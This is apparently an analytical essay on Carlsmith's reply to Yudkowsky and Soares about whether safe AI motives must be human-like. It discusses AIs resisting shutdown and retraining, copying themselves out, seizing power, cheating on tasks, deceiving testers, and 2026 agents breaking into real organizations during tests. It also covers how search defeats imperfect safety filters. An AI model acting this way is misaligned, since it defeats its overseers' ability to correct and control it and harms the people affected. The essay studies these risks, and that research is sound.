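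The second premise rests on what happens when a very powerful AI pursues a goal without limit. An AI whose goal differed slightly from ours might behave well while it had only ordinary options. If it could arrange the whole future, it would look for the state of the world that scored highest by its own standard, and in that state the small difference could matter more than anything the two goals had in common.

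Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, is unsure about the first premise. He points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them want it directly. But a language model learns what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" early in its training, so those concepts can shape its motives. He also complains that people who expect disaster treat each strange failure as evidence for their view but learn nothing from the many cases where models behave well in new situations.

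Still, he finds the premise plausible. In one set of transcripts he quotes, a model deciding whether to cheat on a task kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions", which no person would do when thinking through a temptation.

Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) uses "human-like" in a special sense. A motive is human-like if human concepts structure it, even if no person has that motive. An AI that wanted nothing but paperclips would qualify if it meant by "paperclip" what we mean. Human-likeness in this sense is a similarity in internal representations, and it implies nothing about whether the AI would choose as a person would.

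### Imperfect generalization and catastrophic generalization

Carlsmith then supposes that the first premise is true. If an AI's motives are alien, it will behave strangely on some inputs. To show that this leads to catastrophe, one also has to show that it will behave strangely on the particular inputs where it could do great harm, and that the strange behaviour will consist of seizing power. He thinks the book mostly establishes that generalization will be imperfect and then treats this as enough.

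Carlsmith draws an analogy with image classifiers. They are clearly alien, since someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier calls it a school bus while any person still sees a gorilla. Yet classifiers sort most new photographs adequately, including many unlike their training data. Carlsmith suggests that an AI could similarly refuse, reliably enough, to do dangerous things for reasons no person would share.

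The comparisons on distorted images partly support Carlsmith. Several networks were more accurate than people while making different errors, so alien processing does not by itself rule out good performance on unfamiliar inputs. But "reliably enough" is a stricter standard when errors are irreversible. Getting 99.9 per cent of unusual pictures right is excellent for a classifier, but a fleet of AI agents that refused 99.9 per cent of 10,000 opportunities to do irreversible damage would still take ten of them. Carlsmith accepts that the standard has to be radically higher for an AI that might destroy the world.

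He also concedes that unfamiliar motives make an AI harder to predict. If we knew that a system classified cats just as people do, we would be more confident about its answer for any new picture and would expect its mistakes to be the kind people make. In his account, this is the main advantage of human-likeness. A developer who can't rely on human-likeness needs another source of confidence about new cases, such as extensive testing of how similar systems generalize.

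Carlsmith hopes that more capable AIs will follow instructions about as reliably as the models of 2025 did, and thinks that people could then get a great deal of help from them, including with safety research. The break-ins of 2026 make that standard look too low for agents with access to real computer systems. The break-ins also don't fit the story of alien goals especially well. The agents were apparently trying to succeed at the tests they had been given, so even a system with an ordinary aim can pursue it in a way that no employee would.

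### Refusing an action and pursuing an outcome

The rest of Carlsmith's reply depends on what sort of motive has to generalize. Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI with values so good that people could safely let it run the future. Carlsmith agrees that current methods could not produce one, and says developers should not try to. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, because it could do more good that way. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions without going "rogue", which covers resisting shutdown, copying themselves to outside computers and seizing power.

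The motives that matter for this apply to actions rather than outcomes. An honest person in his sense refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies later, whereas someone who wanted to minimize the number of lies would tell the one. An AI could refuse to resist shutdown in the same way that the honest person refuses to lie. It would reject any plan that involved resisting, but it wouldn't try to reduce the amount of resistance in the world, which might itself require a lot of power.

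Carlsmith argues that such refusals tolerate small errors. An AI might care about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept from honesty that agrees with it on everything in training. This AI will sometimes judge a strange case differently from an AI that cares about honesty, but honest people also disagree. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about whether a misleading silence counts as a lie. If we trust Sally not to deceive us in some unusual situation, that disagreement alone gives us little reason to distrust Bob.

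Errors in a learned concept matter much more when an AI pursues a goal without limit. A slightly wrong concept of a cat causes an occasional mistake in recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, but a search for the most cat-like image possible leads to whatever the concept gets most wrong. Carlsmith thinks of a refusal as a filter that removes dishonest options and leaves the AI to choose among the rest on other grounds, so the AI does not have to find the most honest action conceivable.

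The filter also needs the right strength. An AI that cares only a little about honesty will give it up for a large enough gain. But one that accepts no risk of saying something false may be useless, because nearly every statement carries some risk. Carlsmith guesses that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, so developers have to find a weight on honesty that is high enough for temptations nobody has tested.

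### When a system searches for the exceptions

An audience member at the talk objected that image classifiers behave normally on new pictures because they only apply what they have learned and do not search. A more capable AI may consider an enormous number of plans and pick the one that looks best, and this search will tend to find the strange cases where a slightly wrong concept fails. The questioner added that even two people who agree about everyday matters would probably disagree about the options such a search found.

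Suppose that an AI's filter wrongly passes one forbidden plan in 1,000, and that its mistakes are independent. If the AI happens to consider one forbidden plan during a task, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the plan gets through. If it examines 10,000 forbidden plans because they would all help with the task, a filter with the same error rate will pass about ten of them, and the chance that it passes at least one is over 99.99 per cent.

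Searches of this kind have already defeated systems that do very well on ordinary inputs, as in the attacks on KataGo. The reward-seeker in Theorem 1 exploits an imitator's small errors in a similar way.

Carlsmith agreed that search is a good reason to worry about generalization, and his essay discusses a version of the problem called "nearest unblocked neighbor". If developers teach an AI not to lie but leave it with a strong long-term goal, it may find a way to gain power without saying anything that counts as a lie. He gave two answers. First, an AI's refusals need not be what it optimizes, so the search may put less pressure on them than the objection assumes. Second, even if the most "schmonest" action differs greatly from the most honest one, there is no particular reason for it to involve taking over the world.

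The second answer is sound for an AI looking for the most honest action, but an AI that looks for the most profitable action and treats honesty as an obstacle is a harder case. Carlsmith accepts that people will want AIs to pursue long-term aims such as making money, and that these aims will then put pressure on the filter. His reply therefore works best for AIs with modest aims or few dangerous options. In the calculation above, if only ten forbidden plans are available, the chance that any gets through falls to 1 per cent. Limiting what an AI can do, which Carlsmith calls option control, thus makes the same imperfect filter far safer.

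They also affect the third premise. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a takeover as having almost no downside for the AI, so that the slightest wish for more resources is enough to motivate one. If an attempt could fail and would have real downsides, an AI with some ambition might still prefer to do as it was told.

### A jump in ability is more than a new input

Another questioner asked how much the reply depends on AI improving gradually. If an AI became vastly more capable in a short time, its situation would change so much that its earlier good behaviour might not predict how it would behave afterwards.

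When a learned system f_θ(x) meets a new situation, the input x changes but the parameters θ do not, so it is still the system that was tested. Further training changes θ, which means the earlier tests were done on a different system. The increase in ability will usually change x as well, because a more capable AI notices more options. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in online material that Carlsmith quotes, where they predict that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training.

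Carlsmith proposes keeping the two changes apart. Developers would raise an AI's ability only while it had no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at the new level, and then give it more freedom without altering it. He compares this to running a copy of a human brain on a computer. You could get to know the copy well before trusting it with something important, but it would be foolish to give it an experimental drug for intelligence on the same day you gave it that responsibility.

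This advice is sensible, and the fine-tuning studies support it, since they found that even narrow further training could alter behaviour on unrelated questions. It is less certain that developers would follow it. A third questioner described a company that has just invented a new kind of AI, quite different from its predecessors. A rival has stolen the older model, and the managers want a million copies of the new one running the research within two months. Carlsmith did not claim his approach would cope with this. He said a new paradigm would be a great reason to expect old safety methods to fail, and that he usually has in mind AIs built in roughly the present way.

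He also worried that an AI might start to deceive its testers when its abilities jump. Under his plan, developers first get an AI to follow instructions where it can do no harm, then rule out such deception by separate means, and only then study how its good behaviour carries over to dangerous situations. If an AI behaves well to mislead its testers, that study is worthless, however human-like the AI's answers are.

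The objection about ability is more serious than the one about search, because a jump in ability can both change the system and make the evidence about it unreliable.

### Do open-ended tasks require human generalization?

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated a similar question with a reader, zhukeepa, in the comments on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). zhukeepa thought an AI can safely generalize in its own way on narrow tasks, such as playing Go, proving theorems and much of engineering. On sufficiently open-ended tasks, however, an innocent mistake could be catastrophic, so the AI has to generalize as a person does, which requires human representations. This would be unnecessary if developers could break the open-ended task into narrow ones.

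One of zhukeepa's examples was Google's search for a chief executive. The founders wanted somebody technical and brilliant who was also a hippie at heart, a quality that is very hard to explain to a person who doesn't already understand it. An AI working from a written list of requirements might choose a candidate who met them all but was still wrong for the job.

Christiano replied that such examples show how much people know without being able to say it, but not that an AI needs the same knowledge to be safe. He agreed that AIs would probably generalize differently from people, and for that reason did not want safety to depend on detailed predictions of how they would generalize. He hoped that an AI could avoid actively doing harm in new situations, even if it performed badly there. He thought that subtle, innocent mistakes with catastrophic results were rare. Generalizing like a human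 would also be a poor defence against some of them, such as accidentally starting a nuclear war.

Christiano and zhukeepa's most useful disagreement was over whether an AI would know when to ask. In zhukeepa's view, the AI had to recognize any action its user would consider momentous, which seemed to require human judgement. Christiano thought simple considerations would usually be enough, such as whether an action is irreversible or uses a lot of resources. For example, an AI would need very little sophistication to notice that signing a permanently binding agreement is a big decision, even though deciding whether to sign it takes a great deal.

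If Christiano is right, an AI only needs to agree with people about which decisions are important, which is a much weaker requirement than making the same decisions. This seems plausible for catastrophes, but the weaker requirement would not catch the hospital assistant's empty promise to a frightened patient, which uses no resources.

Recent events also count against some of Christiano's optimism. Wei Dai had imagined an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano expected a competent agent to avoid such an easy mistake. The agents of 2026 were competent enough to break into real organizations, but they still made it. They may have misjudged where the test ended, or they may have given the limits too little weight. Human concepts would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

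### People are not reliably safe either

Carlsmith's talk gives reasons to doubt that a fully human-like system would be safe, as the argument so far has assumed. He asked his listeners how they would feel about a human being as an all-powerful dictator of the universe, and answered, "Not great." His essay adds that the usual theoretical reasons for expecting disaster from slightly wrong values also apply to differences between people's values. Anyone who accepts those reasons should worry about powerful people too, though AIs may differ from us far more than we differ from each other.

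The closest evidence of how a person would use such power comes from rulers whom nobody could remove, some of whom killed millions of their own subjects. This evidence is imperfect, because people who gain such power may have wanted it more than most. But no ruler has had the power that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so even a perfect imitation of a decent person would give us no more assurance about how it would use that power than the person could.

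Some human traits would be unwelcome even in a system with little power. People resist being killed and having their values changed by force. A system that closely matched human choices would presumably resist shutdown and retraining, which its developers most need it to accept. Carlsmith also notes that many AI safety measures would be wrong if applied to a person, and that a system with a human-like character might react to them as a person would. For shutdown, developers therefore need to specify acceptable conduct, because an accurate prediction of what people do would be the wrong specification.

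Copying creates a further problem. Suppose one nurse in 100 would steal drugs if she had the key to the cabinet. A hospital with 100 nurses can expect about one thief, and the other 99 may well notice. Now suppose the hospital replaces its whole staff with 100 perfect copies of one nurse chosen at random. The expected number of thieves is still one, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 will steal, including those who count the drugs. Each copy is as human-like as possible at all four levels, but the hospital has lost a safeguard that depended on its nurses being different people.
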